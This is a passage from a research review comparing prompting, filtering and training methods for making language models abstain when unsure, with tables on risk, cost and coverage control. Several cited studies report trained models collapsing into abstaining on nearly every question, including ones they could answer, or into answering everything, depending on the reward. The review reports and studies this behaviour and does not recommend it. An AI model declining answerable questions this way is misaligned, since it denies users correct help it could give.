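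When a trained model beats a prompted one, part of the gain may come from practice at the task, which the prompted model never had. A fairer test would train one model for accuracy alone, give it the abstention instruction, and compare it with a model trained to abstain. But training for accuracy alone may stop the instruction from working. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama with the same reward for abstentions as for errors, it answered every question even with no documents to consult, although their prompt allowed "I don't know".

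The result shows that an untrained model's replies contain enough information for a filter to abstain about as well as a trained model does. It doesn't show that an instruction selects as well as training does, because Zhang and colleagues prompted the starting model only for an answer and didn't measure any abstention instruction. An instructed model also usually has to decide in a single reply, while a filter based on semantic entropy compares eleven replies to decide whether to release one.

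An instruction may use such information poorly, as it did with GPT-4o, whose confidence scores were a better guide than its own cautious abstentions.

### Training for accuracy and filtering afterwards

If abstention training helps mostly by improving answers, a developer could train for accuracy and use a filter to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. The table shows average risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. UCPO, another reward method, adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

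| Coverage set by | Abstention training | No training, semantic entropy filter | Accuracy training, probe filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

An untrained model with a filter beat R-Tuning in all nine combinations of model and question set. This version of R-Tuning trained models to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to each answer, and answers marked "unsure" counted as abstentions. TruthRL beat the untrained model in eight of the nine combinations, but did only about as well as accuracy training plus a probe.

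Terven and colleagues reached a compatible result with far less computing power. They varied the reward training of Qwen3-14B in three ways, including whether the reward depended on the threshold stated in the prompt. None of these changes brought a consistent gain, though the separate answer-selecting component described earlier did. Each reward run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might have shown a difference.

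### Costs

An instruction adds a few words to each prompt and takes some time to choose, by comparing wordings on sample questions. Fine-tuning Llama 2 required sampling ten replies to each of 78,899 training questions, about 789,000 in all, to label the data before training began. Supervised training then used eight A100 graphics processors, and reward training used 32. Zhang and colleagues' reward training generated and graded about 400,000 replies for each model on a typical dataset.

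| Method | Work before use | Extra work per question | How to change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write and test wordings | Almost none | Reword the prompt |
| Semantic entropy filter | Choose a cut-off | Ten more replies, compared by meaning | Move the cut-off |
| Probe filter | Grade sample answers, fit a classifier | Almost none | Move the cut-off |
| Training on labels | Sample, grade and train | None | Relabel and retrain |
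| Reward training | Sample and grade throughout training | None | Retrain with other rewards |

The instruction and the semantic entropy filter work with closed models. A probe needs access to activations, and training needs the weights or a fine-tuning service from the provider.

Training also depends on good grading. When Wei and colleagues graded replies with a simple rule instead of a language model, the trained model abstained on nearly everything and gave essentially no right answers.

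### Control over coverage

In principle, a developer could set coverage by changing the reward for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three such rewards, which should have led the model to answer only when its confidence exceeded 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. The table shows the resulting coverage for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
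|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47% | 23% | 73% |

Coverage moved by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, and on PopQA it moved in the wrong direction. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −1, the same as for an error, made the model answer almost everything. Raising it to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly. GPT-5 mini reacted in much the same way when a prompt stated the payoffs.

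Control isn't always this poor. In Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG with documents, the same three rewards produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. Qwen-3-4B also responded steadily to changes in the reward in the medical test. Granite-3.3-2B, however, went from 7% abstention at a reward of −0.25 to 78% at zero and 100% at +0.3. Given only the instruction, it was right 48% of the time when it answered, and a reward of zero makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would therefore switch from answering to abstaining at a reward of about zero.

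Once a model abstains on everything, further training may not get it to answer again. If every reply in a group is "I don't know", all the replies earn the same reward and none scores above the average, so the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports a model with 7 billion parameters that started by answering about half of what it knew, stopped answering within ten training steps, and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more.

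*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found a similar switch in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompt let the model reply "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. When the penalty for errors was below a critical level, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. At four times that level, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the critical level, it was mildly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of the eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

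Training can also let a number in the prompt control how cautious a model is. The "caution levels" model in the first table was trained on ten sets of labels, each based on a different standard for counting a question as known, plus one set in which every reply was an abstention. A line before each question stated a level from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues could then make the model more or less cautious by changing the number, and at each level it performed about as well as a model trained only for that level. Thresholds in the prompt had little effect on the small open models in Moon's test, but those models had never been trained to link such numbers to their own errors.
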